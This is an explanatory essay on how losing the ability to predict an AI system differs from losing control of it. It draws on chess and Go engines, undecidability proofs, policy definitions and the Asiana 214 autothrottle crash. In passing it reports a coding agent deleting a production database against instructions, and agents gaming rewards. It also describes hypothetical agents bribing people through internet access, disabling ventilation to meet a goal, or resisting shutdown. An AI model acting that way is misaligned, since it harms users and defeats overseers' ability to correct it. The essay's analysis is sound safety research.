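# Losing the ability to predict an AI system, and how that differs from losing direct control of it

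## What direct control, prediction and understanding each mean

Loss of control is one of the risks of advanced AI that researchers, companies and governments raise most often. It usually means that people can no longer direct, correct or switch off an AI system. Loss of predictability means that the people responsible for a system can no longer foresee the behaviour that matters for safety, though they may still have all the controls they started with. The two often occur together, and much writing on AI risk treats them as the same thing, but they need not occur together. This raises the practical question of whether a system whose behaviour nobody can foresee is already out of control, or merely inconvenient as long as the off switch works.

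*Direct control* is the ability to start, redirect or stop a system at will by one's own instruction or action. *Prediction* is saying in advance what a system will do or bring about, better than chance and in time to act on it. *Understanding* is knowing why a system does what it does, whether or not one can predict what it will do next. Control is a power, while the other two are kinds of knowledge. People probably confuse them in ordinary talk because the person who knows a machine best is so often the one operating it.

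The small qualifications matter. A brake that works only on some days doesn't give its driver control when she chooses, and a forecast that arrives at the same time as the event is useless, however accurate. The definition of direct control doesn't include prediction. Some researchers think any sound definition of control must include it, and this causes much of the disagreement over the term.

### Four everyday combinations

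A kettle's owner can both predict and control it. She knows the water will boil within a few minutes, and she can switch the kettle off before then.

A person can control a music player on shuffle without being able to predict it. The listener doesn't know which song comes next, but the pause button works every time, so it would be odd to say that he had lost control of the player. People can predict tides but can't control them. Printed tables give the time of high water at a port years ahead, but no one can delay it. With earthquakes, people can do neither, since no one can name the day a fault will slip or stop it once it does.

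A captain with a tide table can't move the tide, but she can choose to arrive when there is enough water in the harbour. Being able to predict the tide gives her control over when the ship gets in.

The music player is closer to the worry about AI, but it is harmless because the listener can tolerate every song in the library and can press pause long before a bad song does any damage. If the same shuffling mechanism, with the same button, controlled the valves of a chemical plant, the operator would have as much direct control as the listener. But opening one wrong valve might cause harm before she could press the button, and pressing it afterwards wouldn't put the chemicals back in the tank. The danger of having control without prediction seems to depend a good deal on *reversibility*, which is whether people can undo the effects of an action after they notice it.

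### Predictable by whom, how far ahead and how finely

A *fine-grained* prediction is a forecast of a particular action or answer, such as which song will play next. A *coarse* prediction is a forecast of an outcome, a range or a rate, but not of the particular actions. For example, nobody can predict the day of an earthquake, but engineers can say with some confidence that a region on an active fault will eventually shake hard, and they write building codes based on that.

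*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, builds this dependence into a formal definition. The forecaster has to predict a "validity indicator", meaning any measurable result that people care about, such as safe arrival or a correct answer, but doesn't have to reproduce what the system does. The paper calls the system's own task the base problem and the task of forecasting its success the "alt" problem. If the base problem is driving to the mountains, the alt problem is predicting before departure whether the car will get there safely, which may be much easier or much harder than driving.

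Unpredictability, written $\mathbb{Q}$, is then

$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat p \,\in\, \mathcal{F}_b} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, S\big(\hat p(V_{t+h} \mid H_{\le t}),\; v\big) \Big]$$

$V$ is the indicator, $h$ is how far ahead the forecast reaches, and $H$ is the record of everything up to the moment of forecasting. A forecaster $\hat p$ gives a probability for each possible result, and $\mathcal{F}_b$ is the family of forecasters that someone could build with a given amount $b$ of data, time and computing power. $S$ is a penalty that grows as the forecast strays from $v$, the result that occurs. The formula averages this penalty over many cases and picks the forecaster in $\mathcal{F}_b$ with the lowest average. Unpredictability is the error that remains with that forecaster.

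Calling a system unpredictable is incomplete without saying who is predicting, what they are predicting, and how far ahead. A music player on shuffle is unpredictable to its listener but perfectly predictable to an engineer who has the random seed, the number the software uses to generate the order of songs. A chatbot's next answer may be hard to predict even when its error rate over ten thousand answers is easy to predict. Someone may forecast a system's behavior well for tomorrow but badly for next year. A forecast may also cover what the whole field of AI will be able to do in several years.

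*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses the example of six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F, which all have the same average performance of 62.5 per cent. Car A's performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, so a simple statistical curve with that one input predicts it well. Car B's depends in the same way on fog. Predicting C or D requires both facts, and no simple formula works for E or F even with both. If all six cars have the same brake pedal, their passengers have the same direct control. But A's passenger can look at a map beforehand and decide to take the train, while F's passenger finds out how the car performs only on the road. The paper calls the conditions in which people can expect a system to work its "validity envelope". An unreliable car can still be worth using for someone who knows what those conditions are.

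The forecaster also varies. A person forecasts when she decides not to trust a chatbot with a particular question. The system itself can attach a level of confidence to its answers, or a separate model can learn from the system's past results to predict when it will probably fail. Some forecasters work before the system runs, while others, such as content filters, judge its output before anyone acts on it. A filter runs too late to predict what the system writes but early enough to predict what harm the writing would do, so the distinction between predicting a problem and catching one is blurred here.

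A predictable system can still be unsafe. A car that crashes on every trip has an unpredictability of zero, just like a car that never crashes. The paper derives this from its own formula and therefore recommends a balance between good results and predictable ones.

Prediction and understanding can each exist without the other. The curve for car A doesn't explain why bends matter to the car, so its makers could forecast its failures for years without learning whether the cameras or the steering were at fault. The mechanics of a coin toss are well understood, yet nobody can call an ordinary toss of a fair coin better than chance. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calculates that, for a biased coin that lands heads seven times in ten, a forecaster who knows the bias and always says "70 per cent heads" has an average squared error of 0.21. Someone who knew nothing and always said 50 per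 cent would average 0.25, so knowing the bias exactly improves the forecast only a little.

If a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, a forecast of any single toss will often be wrong, but the number of heads in a thousand tosses will fall between about 670 and 730 nineteen times in twenty. Anyone who hopes to oversee an AI system through its error rate, without foreseeing each error, is relying on something like this. The range holds only if the tosses don't influence one another and the coin stays the same. If a single cause could turn all thousand tosses at once, the range would be useless.

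### How definitions of loss of control treat prediction

Official definitions of loss of control mostly don't mention prediction explicitly. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the European Union's AI Act, refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes more of the passage, which also lists possible sources of such risks. These include deception, self-replication, resistance to changes of goal and misalignment (a system pursuing something other than what its developers or users intend), but not unpredictability.

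The word "reliably" complicates the plain reading, however. Knowing that one can reliably direct a model means knowing how it will respond to instructions one hasn't given yet, which is a prediction. A defender of the plain reading could answer that a brake can be reliable without anyone knowing it, so the Code requires the ability to direct a model, not knowledge that one has it. That seems right about the wording, but the distinction helps less in practice, because a developer who has to show that a model will stop on command can only do so by predicting that it will.

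The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by international experts, defines loss of control more narrowly, counting only cases where AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this narrow wording to reserve emergency planning for catastrophic cases and leave lesser ones to other procedures. The 2025 edition of the Safety Report referred instead to having no clear path to regaining control, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also uses that phrase.

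Both the Safety Report and the Singapore statement allow for an active and a passive form of losing control. In the active form, AI systems work against the people who oversee them. In the passive form, people give up *oversight*, which is watching a system and intervening when it departs from what they want. They may trust the system's decisions too much, or competitors may push them into delegating more than they would like, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to check. Prediction and understanding matter in the passive form because the switch may still work when nobody can tell when to use it. Whether that meets the 2026 definition depends on how damaging it would be to use the switch. If a hospital network has come to run on the system, using it might be very damaging.

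Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, show how much the European and international definitions differ. One of their examples is a coding system that wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The European definition arguably covers this case, because the user couldn't reliably direct the system, but the international one doesn't, because he easily regained control afterwards. The case also combines two losses that should be kept separate. When the system deleted the database, the user had lost prediction, because he hadn't foreseen the deletion, and direct control, because the system hadn't followed his instruction.

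A few definitions do mention prediction. Stix and colleagues quote the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an American bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025. It lists several ways in which a system can be out of control, including subverting its shutdown mechanism and behaving "in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". These are separate criteria, so on a plain reading an unpredictable system could meet the definition even if its off switch still worked, provided its behavior was harmful to humanity.

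The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under *explicit* control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under *implicit* control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under *aligned* control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under *delegated* control, it doesn't wait for an order. It takes the passenger to the gym because it judges that a workout would do him good.

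Yampolskiy's concern is that none of these gives both control and safety. With explicit control, the passenger can predict exactly what the car will do, but that action is dangerous. As the car interprets more, his predictions about where it will stop get worse, but he has better grounds for predicting that it will stop safely. When the car takes him to the gym, he may have lost both kinds of prediction, unless he knows how the car makes decisions about his health.

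Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) use this scheme in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They place loss of control in the two middle kinds, where a system interprets what people ask of it. Crediting Yampolskiy, they define it as a failure in which developers "can no longer reliably predict or steer" the system's behaviour. In ordinary English, this means that developers can do neither, and on that reading the music player is clearly under control. Yet the paper adds that its definition leaves room for an AI that is "merely unpredictable", without goals of its own, which suggests that losing prediction may be enough by itself to count as loss of control.

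Uuk and colleagues include unpredictability in their definition of loss of control because someone who can't predict a system's actions can't reliably control them. This is true of which actions the system takes, but not of whether it runs at all. A listener using shuffle can't choose which song plays, but he can still start or stop the music. The paper's review of the evidence leaves out systems that are merely unpredictable and concentrates on those that seek power, because the researchers consider a system that resists correction much harder to recover from. In effect, they treat losing the ability to correct a system as worse than losing the ability to predict it, even though their definition includes both.

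For the philosopher Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, control has no single test. It comes in degrees, along dimensions that he draws from earlier work:

- whether the thing follows one's values, wishes or instructions
- whether one understands it, and in how much detail
- whether one can monitor it
- how precisely, how often and how easily one can intervene
- whether one can change, update or stop it

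Nyholm lists understanding, monitoring and intervention as aspects of control. The list doesn't name prediction, but Nyholm allows that it may be incomplete. Different people may hold different aspects of control. For example, an engineer may understand a machine that only the operator can switch off.

Prediction is implicit in another of his distinctions, between more and less direct control. A driver controls the car's direction directly, by turning the wheel. No one can will himself out of a bad mood, but someone who knows that jazz tends to help can put some on. This indirect control depends on a coarse prediction, and he would lose it if he didn't know that jazz helps. Training a language model looks more like using jazz to change a mood than like steering a car, because developers choose examples and rewards that they expect to produce a certain kind of behaviour.

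*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control by what people can do rather than by what the machine does. People are in control if they can set goals they could plausibly reach and then reach them reliably, where the goals wouldn't come about anyway. This excludes wanting the sun to rise tomorrow, which will happen without anyone acting, and winning the lottery honestly, which no one can do reliably. Control also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. People can lose control without any AI gaining it, as when automatically generated evidence overwhelms a court.

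On this account, the captain with the tide table is in control of her arrival even though she has no power over the water. Chin and colleagues say their framework doesn't require humans to have control over AI systems, provided that humans keep control of what they care about. Prediction could then partly substitute for an off switch, since a company that knew where a system would fail could plan around the failures. Conversely, someone with a working off switch would not be in control if the system surprised her so often that she no longer reached her own goals.

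In the safety engineering method that Barrett and colleagues apply to AI, engineers set limits within which a system has to stay, and control has failed once the system is outside them. Which actions led it there matters less. When engineers look for causes of the failure, one place they check is the controller's model of the process it controls. A wrong expectation is therefore a possible cause of losing control, not the loss itself.

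### Three positions

These definitions support at least three views of how prediction relates to control. The views have different implications for a chess engine, an airliner, a stock market, autonomous weapons and several language models. In each of these cases, people have either had prediction or control without the other, or tested the connection between the two.

One view is that prediction is part of control. Someone who can't foresee what a system will do doesn't control it, even if she could stop it at any moment. The American bill leans this way, as do Uuk and colleagues on the broader reading of their definition, and there is a proposal in international law to prohibit autonomous weapons on grounds of unpredictability. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* comes close to it. The paper describes control as being able to stop a system, reject its decisions and correct its behaviour,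 and it quotes an earlier work that calls predictability "a prerequisite for effective human control". (A prerequisite isn't quite a part. Petrol is a prerequisite for driving.)

The music player is the obvious problem for this view. A defender can reasonably reply that the listener does foresee everything that matters to him, since he knows the next song will come from his own library, but this means giving up the claim that he needs to foresee the particular song. A stronger defense would be a case in which the switch worked, the people in charge could undo whatever had gone wrong, and it still made sense to say that they had lost control.

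Others would say that prediction is only a means to control. People use it to decide when to intervene and what to prepare for, but slow effects, quick alarms and good backups can take its place. The European definition fits this view most easily. If this view is right, unpredictable systems should be safe to run wherever the person with the off switch can notice trouble and act before the damage is done.

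How often that holds is a factual matter, and an off switch may solve only part of the problem. Stix and colleagues distinguish two difficulties in ending an AI incident: preventing the system from taking further unintended actions, and interrupting the harmful process it has already started. They compare the second to halting a row of dominoes in mid-fall, and note that this doesn't include standing the fallen ones up again. An off switch deals with the first difficulty but perhaps not the second, and it doesn't undo harm already done. Where that harm matters, foresight seems less like a convenience, though someone who holds this view can still call it a means.

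The third view is that control does need prediction, but only coarse prediction. People can oversee a system if they know in outline what it will bring about, even if they can't predict its particular actions. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a firm that asks a language model for a marketing speech. The firm wants to be surprised by the wording, but it needs to know beforehand that the speech will keep to the outline, offend nobody and sell the product. Much of the point of AI is to get work that its users couldn't have produced themselves, and requiring a forecast of every step would remove that benefit. Coarse prediction may also be the only kind possible if, as one well-known argument holds, people can't foresee each move of a system smarter than they are.

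This view is compatible with treating prediction as a means, but anyone who holds it has to answer the worry about the thousand coin tosses. A developer who can say that a model gets one answer in a thousand wrong has predicted something real. Whether that is enough to oversee the model depends on what the wrong answer does, and on whether the error rate stays the same once people use the model in ways the developer never tried.

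## A chess engine whose moves cannot be predicted but whose victory can

Chess and Go programs are the usual example of systems whose results are easier to predict than their actions. In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 over six games. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Neither machine's builders could say what it would play next, but they had direct control of it because they could have switched it off at any time.

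### What the builders knew beforehand

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes how the chess machine of that name chose a move. It worked through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. It scored the positions at the end of these sequences on about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king, and played the move that led to the best score it could secure against good replies. During the 1997 match, it examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches. In three minutes it could look at every sequence about twelve turns long and follow some much further. Its designers understood all of this, but they couldn't do the search in their heads.

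In the second game, Deep Blue moved a bishop to e4. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, by the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat, reports Kasparov's claim that only the top players in the world could find such a move. He even suggested that people had been choosing moves for the machine. Schaeffer and Plaat attribute the move to Deep Blue's search, which first favoured a queen move that won material, then found that Kasparov would get a lot in return. After about fifteen minutes, instead of the usual three, the program settled on the bishop move, which kept the gain without the drawback. Someone who knows how such programs search can follow this explanation afterwards, but couldn't have predicted the move.

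AlphaGo's best-known move is the 37th of its second game against Lee. Google estimated from its own data that a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making it. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) recalls that professional commentators at first took the move for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. If one of those commentators had had the power to veto AlphaGo's moves, he might well have vetoed this one.

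The builders of Deep Blue and AlphaGo were not sure of winning, though people often tell the stories as if they were. Most experts expected Kasparov to take at least four of the six points in 1997, and the Deep Blue team looked on glumly when he won the first game. In *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*, Byford's interview from the morning after AlphaGo's first win, Hassabis said that his team had been calling the match 50-50 and that one of AlphaGo's moves had shocked them. Google wrote afterwards that the final result had surprised everyone, including the company itself.

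The builders of Deep Blue and AlphaGo lacked the evidence they needed to predict a win. The full version of Deep Blue that lost to Kasparov in 1996 had played only six games under tournament conditions, all in that match, and the 1997 machine was new. AlphaGo had a longer record, having won 499 of 500 games against other Go programs, according to Google Research's *AlphaGo*. But those programs were much weaker than Lee, so the record couldn't show how AlphaGo would do against him. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* cites two computer-games experts who still predicted that Lee would win.

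By 2015, according to MIT Technology Review's *Deep Learning Machine Teaches Itself Chess in 72 Hours*, even the best human players had little chance against a modern chess engine running on a smartphone. The phone's owner can't predict the engine's moves, but she can be nearly certain that it will beat her.

### Less sure of the move, surer of the result

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge noticed that authors have trouble writing about minds greater than their own. *Vinge's Principle*, a page on the AI reference site Arbital, applies this to machines. In domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play at least as well by making those moves herself. So a programmer who writes a chess engine that plays better than she does gives up the ability to predict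 its exact moves, at least "without machine aid".

The same page uses the term *Vingean uncertainty* for the way an observer becomes less sure of an engine's next move, but more sure that it will win, as the engine gets stronger.

Chess ratings can put numbers on this. Under the Elo system each player has a rating, and the difference $d$ between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score per game:

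$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal players each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 200 points higher than the opponent has an expected score of 0.76, and one rated 400 points higher has 0.91. Kasparov's rating reached 2820 before the 1997 match, so against a good amateur rated 2020, 800 points lower, his expected score would have been $1/(1 + 10^{-800/400})$, or about 0.99. This isn't quite a 99 per cent chance of winning, because 98 wins and two draws in a hundred games would also average 0.99. The Elo formula uses the results of earlier games and no information about moves, and it assumes that both players will keep playing about as well as they did in those games.

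Now suppose that the amateur tries to predict the stronger player's moves and gets each one right 60 per cent of the time. Her chance of getting all the moves right in a game of forty is

$$0.6^{40} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-9}$$

or about once in 750 million games. For an even chance of getting all forty right, she would have to be right more than 98 per cent of the time on each. The calculation assumes that every move is equally hard to guess and that one success doesn't make the next more likely. If some moves are easier than others, her chances get worse. With twenty moves that she is certain of and twenty that she gets right only one time in five, her average is still 60 per cent, but the chance of a perfect game falls to about one in a hundred trillion. Yet she can say who will win and be right almost every time.

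The 60 per cent is an assumption, but measured figures aren't far from it. One of AlphaGo's networks predicted a human expert's next move 57 per cent of the time, according to Information Age's *Google computer masters Chinese board game Go*, and the previous record was 44 per cent. In chess, Popular Science's *Artificial Intelligence Is Taking Computer Chess Beyond Brute Force* describes a program that played better than 97.8 per cent of rated tournament players. The program picked the best move 46 per cent of the time and one of the three best 70 per cent of the time.

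The stronger player can't always predict the weaker one either. In the fourth game, Lee's 78th move also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, according to Google's data, and AlphaGo lost. The unpredictability comes partly from the gap between the players and partly from the game itself, which has far too many possibilities for either side to work through.

The amateur can be unsure of every move the engine will make and still expect it to win. Suppose a second player chooses its moves by lottery, using her own forecasts of the engine as the odds. If she gives a knight move a 10 per cent chance, the lottery picks it one time in ten. Her forecast for the next move is then the same for both opponents, but she should expect to lose to the engine and may well beat the lottery. A move she thought unlikely is probably a bad one if the lottery produces it, but if the engine plays it, she has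 probably missed something, because she believes the engine selects its moves for their effect on the result. A music player on shuffle is unpredictable in the way the lottery is, while AlphaGo's 37th move was unpredictable in the way the engine is.

### Yampolskiy's proof that a smarter system is unpredictable

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns Vinge's principle into a proof by contradiction about a superintelligence, which it defines as a system smarter than any person.

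1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. She can then make the same decisions herself.
3. That makes her as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition no person is that smart, so the supposition is false.

The second step works only if the forecaster is right about every decision. Someone who predicts 60 per cent of Deep Blue's moves correctly can't play like Deep Blue, so no contradiction arises. The proof therefore rules out only perfect prediction. Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He says that nobody can predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", but that forecasts better than random remain possible and people can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps in between. He also cites a result about computer simulations made of simple interacting cells. Some of these are so complex that the only way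 to learn their exact future is to run them, yet researchers could predict their large-scale behaviour from a simpler model that left out the small details.

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) mark the proof as not rigorous, ask what "superhuman" means, and say that the form of the proof still allows predictions that are imperfect but precise enough. They ask how much predictability would be sufficient but don't answer.

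The answer depends on which decisions matter. Suppose that an operator wants to know whether a system will try to copy itself to another computer. She needs a reliable answer to that one question, not a prediction of the system's next ten thousand steps. The proof doesn't establish whether that question can be answered. Someone who predicts 99.9 per cent of a system's actions could still miss the ones that do harm.

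The third step leads to a contradiction only if the person has to predict the moves unaided. With a copy of Deep Blue on a second computer, she could enter the current position, wait for the answer and predict the move without being any better at chess. She could even play the same moves herself, as people do when they cheat at a tournament with a phone, but that wouldn't make her as good at chess as the engine. Arbital includes the requirement of unaided prediction in its version of the principle, and Yampolskiy's proof needs it too.

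Running a copy of an AI system to predict what it will do has limits. Bailey explains in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that AlphaGo's search involved some random sampling, so a copy wouldn't necessarily choose the same move. The copy also needs the same input as the original. In chess that is the position on the board, but for a system that answers people's emails, it would include emails not yet written. And to give its forecast before the event, the copy has to run faster than the original or start earlier.

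A reader's comment under the Arbital page points out that a person with enough time could get around the proof by working through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper to find its exact move. At one position a second, this would take about four years for each second of Deep Blue's average search, or about 720 years for an ordinary three-minute move. This is a fair objection to the logic, since the proof sets no time limit. But people still can't predict the moves of a much stronger engine by their own thinking in the time a game allows.

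### The argument from undecidability

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue from the limits of computation rather than from a gap in intelligence. They start from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that this problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no single procedure can solve it correctly for every program and input.

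Suppose a procedure could determine whether running any given program would harm people. For any program T that runs in isolation and can't hurt anyone, we could write a second program that runs T and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. The second program does harm exactly when T finishes, so checking it for harm would reveal whether T finishes. No procedure can determine that for every T, so there is no perfect harm-checker. Alfonseca and colleagues define containing a superintelligence as blocking it when it would do harm and letting it act otherwise, so they conclude that no program can do this perfectly either.

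Their argument assumes that a superintelligence could run any program and that it has some way to do harm. Rice's theorem, a more general result, extends the conclusion to any property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) restates the argument using this theorem and notes that the theorem applies to what a program does with its inputs, not to how it is written. Anyone can check a program's length, for example.

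The proof does not depend on intelligence and would hold even if every program were stupid. It rules out any method that works on all programs without error, but people may still be able to prove what a particular program will do. For example, they can tell without a general harm-checker that a program that prints a zero and stops is harmless.

Alfonseca and colleagues' own example, the busy beaver, has since come to illustrate this point. A *busy beaver* is a very simple abstract program that does as much as possible before stopping. When they wrote, mathematicians believed that about 40 five-state programs would run forever but couldn't prove it, so nobody knew for certain which five-state program held the record. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled the matter by deciding whether each of 181,385,789 programs stops. The longest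 run that does stop takes 47,176,870 steps. The general problem is still undecidable, but every case of this size now has an answer. Larger cases get hard very quickly, and by 2010 the six-state record was already more than $10^{36534}$ steps.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that no method can verify every possible AI system, but proposes building particular systems from parts whose behaviour has already been proved. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so it always finishes. If its input is $L$ bits long, one could in principle check its output for all $2^L$ inputs, although for any useful network this would take far too long. It takes far less computation to add a filter after the network that replaces any output it rejects with a harmless one. The system then provably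 never produces anything the filter rejects, even though nobody has predicted what the network itself will produce.

This guarantee is only as good as the filter, and Melo and colleagues admit that the main difficulty is writing down what counts as harmful. Agents are also a problem for the scheme because they run the network in a loop that may never finish. A counter that stops the loop after a fixed number of steps would make it possible in principle to check the agent, but wouldn't make the agent safe.

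Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They note that engineers already prove things about restricted kinds of program, for example in train scheduling, and that people use smartphones every day without proof that no app will start a war. They answer that a superintelligence would have to take in the state of the whole world to be useful for problems such as epidemics and climate change, so nobody could restrict it in that way. This may be right, but it is a claim about which systems people will want, and the theorem doesn't support it. The theorem also doesn't count against forecasts that are good but not certain, such as the forecast that a phone will beat its owner at chess.

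### Why the forecast works in chess

According to Arbital, Vinge's principle implies that someone designing an agent more capable than herself has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the agent will do. She therefore has to reason about the outcomes the agent will produce. This is easy for a chess engine because she knows its goal and the rules limit what can happen, but both conditions can fail for other systems.

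Predicting that Deep Blue will win requires knowing its goal as well as its strength. If a technician accidentally reversed the sign of all its position scores, the machine would search as deeply as before but pick the moves that are worst for itself. An observer who knew only its past results would still expect it to win, and she would be wrong in nearly every game.

Games make the goal unusually easy to know. Hassabis remarked in the interview with Byford that Go gives only one score, for winning or losing at the end. The developers rewarded that result, and it was also what they wanted. Elsewhere, the reward often differs from what developers want. Melo and colleagues describe an agent that is rewarded for its score in a game when its developers want it to finish the game. The agent may discover that some unwanted behaviour earns much more reward than finishing. These developers know what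 they rewarded but not what the agent will pursue as a result, and their forecast depends on what it will pursue.

Yampolskiy argues that sufficiently intelligent agents will share certain intermediate goals whatever their final goals are. If that is right, an observer who doesn't know such a system's final goal might still make the rough, unreassuring prediction that it will try to become more capable.

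The rules matter just as much, because they ensure that the worst a chess engine can do to its opponent is win the game. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain where this protection is missing, meaning that people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or say sharply what it can and can't do there. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board, because she can't imagine all its moves, but containable in the wider world, because she knows it won't reach out and upset the pieces. In noughts and crosses, a more intelligent opponent is containable even on the board, because a person who knows the basic strategies can play perfectly and always get at least a draw.

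According to Yudkowsky, an agent doesn't always have to be smarter than people to be uncontainable. A program that is less capable overall may surprise people by searching among options they have trouble thinking about. He calls an agent *strongly* uncontainable if it can use facts that people don't know to form plans they wouldn't recognise as successful even if they saw them in advance. Someone in the eleventh century could have understood cooling a house with river water, but wouldn't have known from a sketch of an air conditioner that it would cool anything. AlphaGo's 37th move was a milder case, since the commentators knew all the rules and could see afterwards how the move had won. A person who has to approve an agent's plans one by one would be worse off than the commentators if she couldn't tell what a plan would do even after studying it.

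Yudkowsky also warns that every game and every computer is part of the real world. In his thought experiment, a program uses the transistors in its own computer as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. An engine that only searches over legal chess moves cannot consider such a plan, but an agent with access to email and money has a much wider range of actions available.

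When an AI system's goal is known but its means are unrestricted, a prediction that it will succeed may be accurate but leave out what people most need to know. Yampolskiy writes that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. This doesn't matter in chess, because no route to checkmate harms anyone outside the game. But if a factory owner tells an agent to cut the electricity bill, she may correctly predict that the bill will fall without foreseeing that the agent will switch off the ventilation to do it.

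Physical laws also limit what an agent can do. Yampolskiy reports the argument that even an arbitrarily smart agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. But such limits rule out very little of what a factory owner would worry about. She can add narrower ones, such as denying the agent access to the ventilation, which restricts its actions somewhat as the rules of chess restrict a player's moves. Such restrictions can also make the agent less useful. Complete isolation, the extreme case, would mean giving up most of what a capable system could do for people, as Alfonseca and colleagues note.

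### When the system succeeds at the wrong thing

A confident forecast that a system will succeed is good news only for people who want what it is aiming at. If the engine's expected score against a novice is 0.99, the novice's is 0.01. She can predict before the first move that she will almost certainly lose, but she can't control the outcome because she has no move that would change it.

Unlike the captain with the tide table, she can't plan around what she foresees, because the engine responds to every plan she makes. Her foresight mainly helps her decide whether to play at all.

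Alfonseca and colleagues end their paper with a passage in which Norbert Wiener, a founder of the study of control systems, retells the story of the monkey's paw. A man wishes on the paw for 200 pounds and receives it as compensation for his son's death in an accident at work. Wiener compares the paw's magic to learning machines, which also carry out requests literally, and warns against asking for victory when we "do not know what we mean by it". An observer who knew how the paw worked could have predicted that the man would get his money, but the family would have been safer if the paw had usually failed.

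A system with a badly chosen goal does limited damage if it rarely achieves anything. If a harmful goal has an even chance of success, better engineering that raises the chance to 0.99 would make the outcome easier to predict but nearly double the expected harm.

The owner of a chess engine can have both its strength and control over it, because she can switch it off and its moves on the board can't affect the switch. A system that acts in the world may be able to affect its own switch, so it matters a great deal whether a forecast of its success accounts for attempts to stop it. If the system has a 99 per cent chance of success provided that nobody interferes, the owner may have as much control as before. But if the chance is 99 per cent even when she tries to stop the system, the forecast is also that she will fail.

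## An airliner whose controls worked while its crew misjudged the automation

The owner of a chess engine can't predict its moves and doesn't need to, but the pilots of Asiana Airlines flight 214 needed to know what one part of their aircraft would do next, and they were wrong about it. On 6 July 2013 their Boeing 777, flying from Seoul, struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco International Airport. Three of the 291 passengers died and 49 people were seriously injured, according to *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates air accidents.

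The pilots had direct control throughout the approach because they could take hold of the thrust levers, which set engine power, and override the automation. The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilot says landing was 'very stressful' before crash* reports that an NTSB investigator told a hearing he knew of no anomalies in the aircraft or its equipment, though tests were still going on.

### From the wrong mode to the seawall

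The 777 has an autopilot, which steers, and an autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers. Either can hold the aircraft's speed. In *speed* mode, the autothrottle holds speed by adding or reducing thrust, like cruise control in a car. In *flight level change* mode, the autopilot holds speed by raising or lowering the nose, while the autothrottle supplies the thrust for a climb or descent. If a pilot overrides the autothrottle in flight level change, it goes into *hold* mode, in which the motors that move the levers lose power and the levers stay where the pilot leaves them.

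The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) describes how the autothrottle entered hold mode. A trainee captain was flying beside a pilot who was instructing for the first time. The radio beam that normally guides a descent was out of service, and the aircraft was too high. To descend faster, the trainee selected flight level change mode. But he had already set a target altitude of 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so the automation began a climb. He disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and pushed the nose down. This put the autothrottle into hold mode 77 seconds before the aircraft hit the seawall.

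At first this did no harm, because the aircraft was too fast and needed to slow down. Once it had slowed to the intended 137 knots, someone had to add thrust again. The trainee thought the autothrottle would do it. He told investigators he believed that it always maintained the selected speed while on, that it would take over again after a manual override, and that it would go to full power by itself if the speed fell too low. According to FlightGlobal, he was "astonished" when it didn't add thrust.

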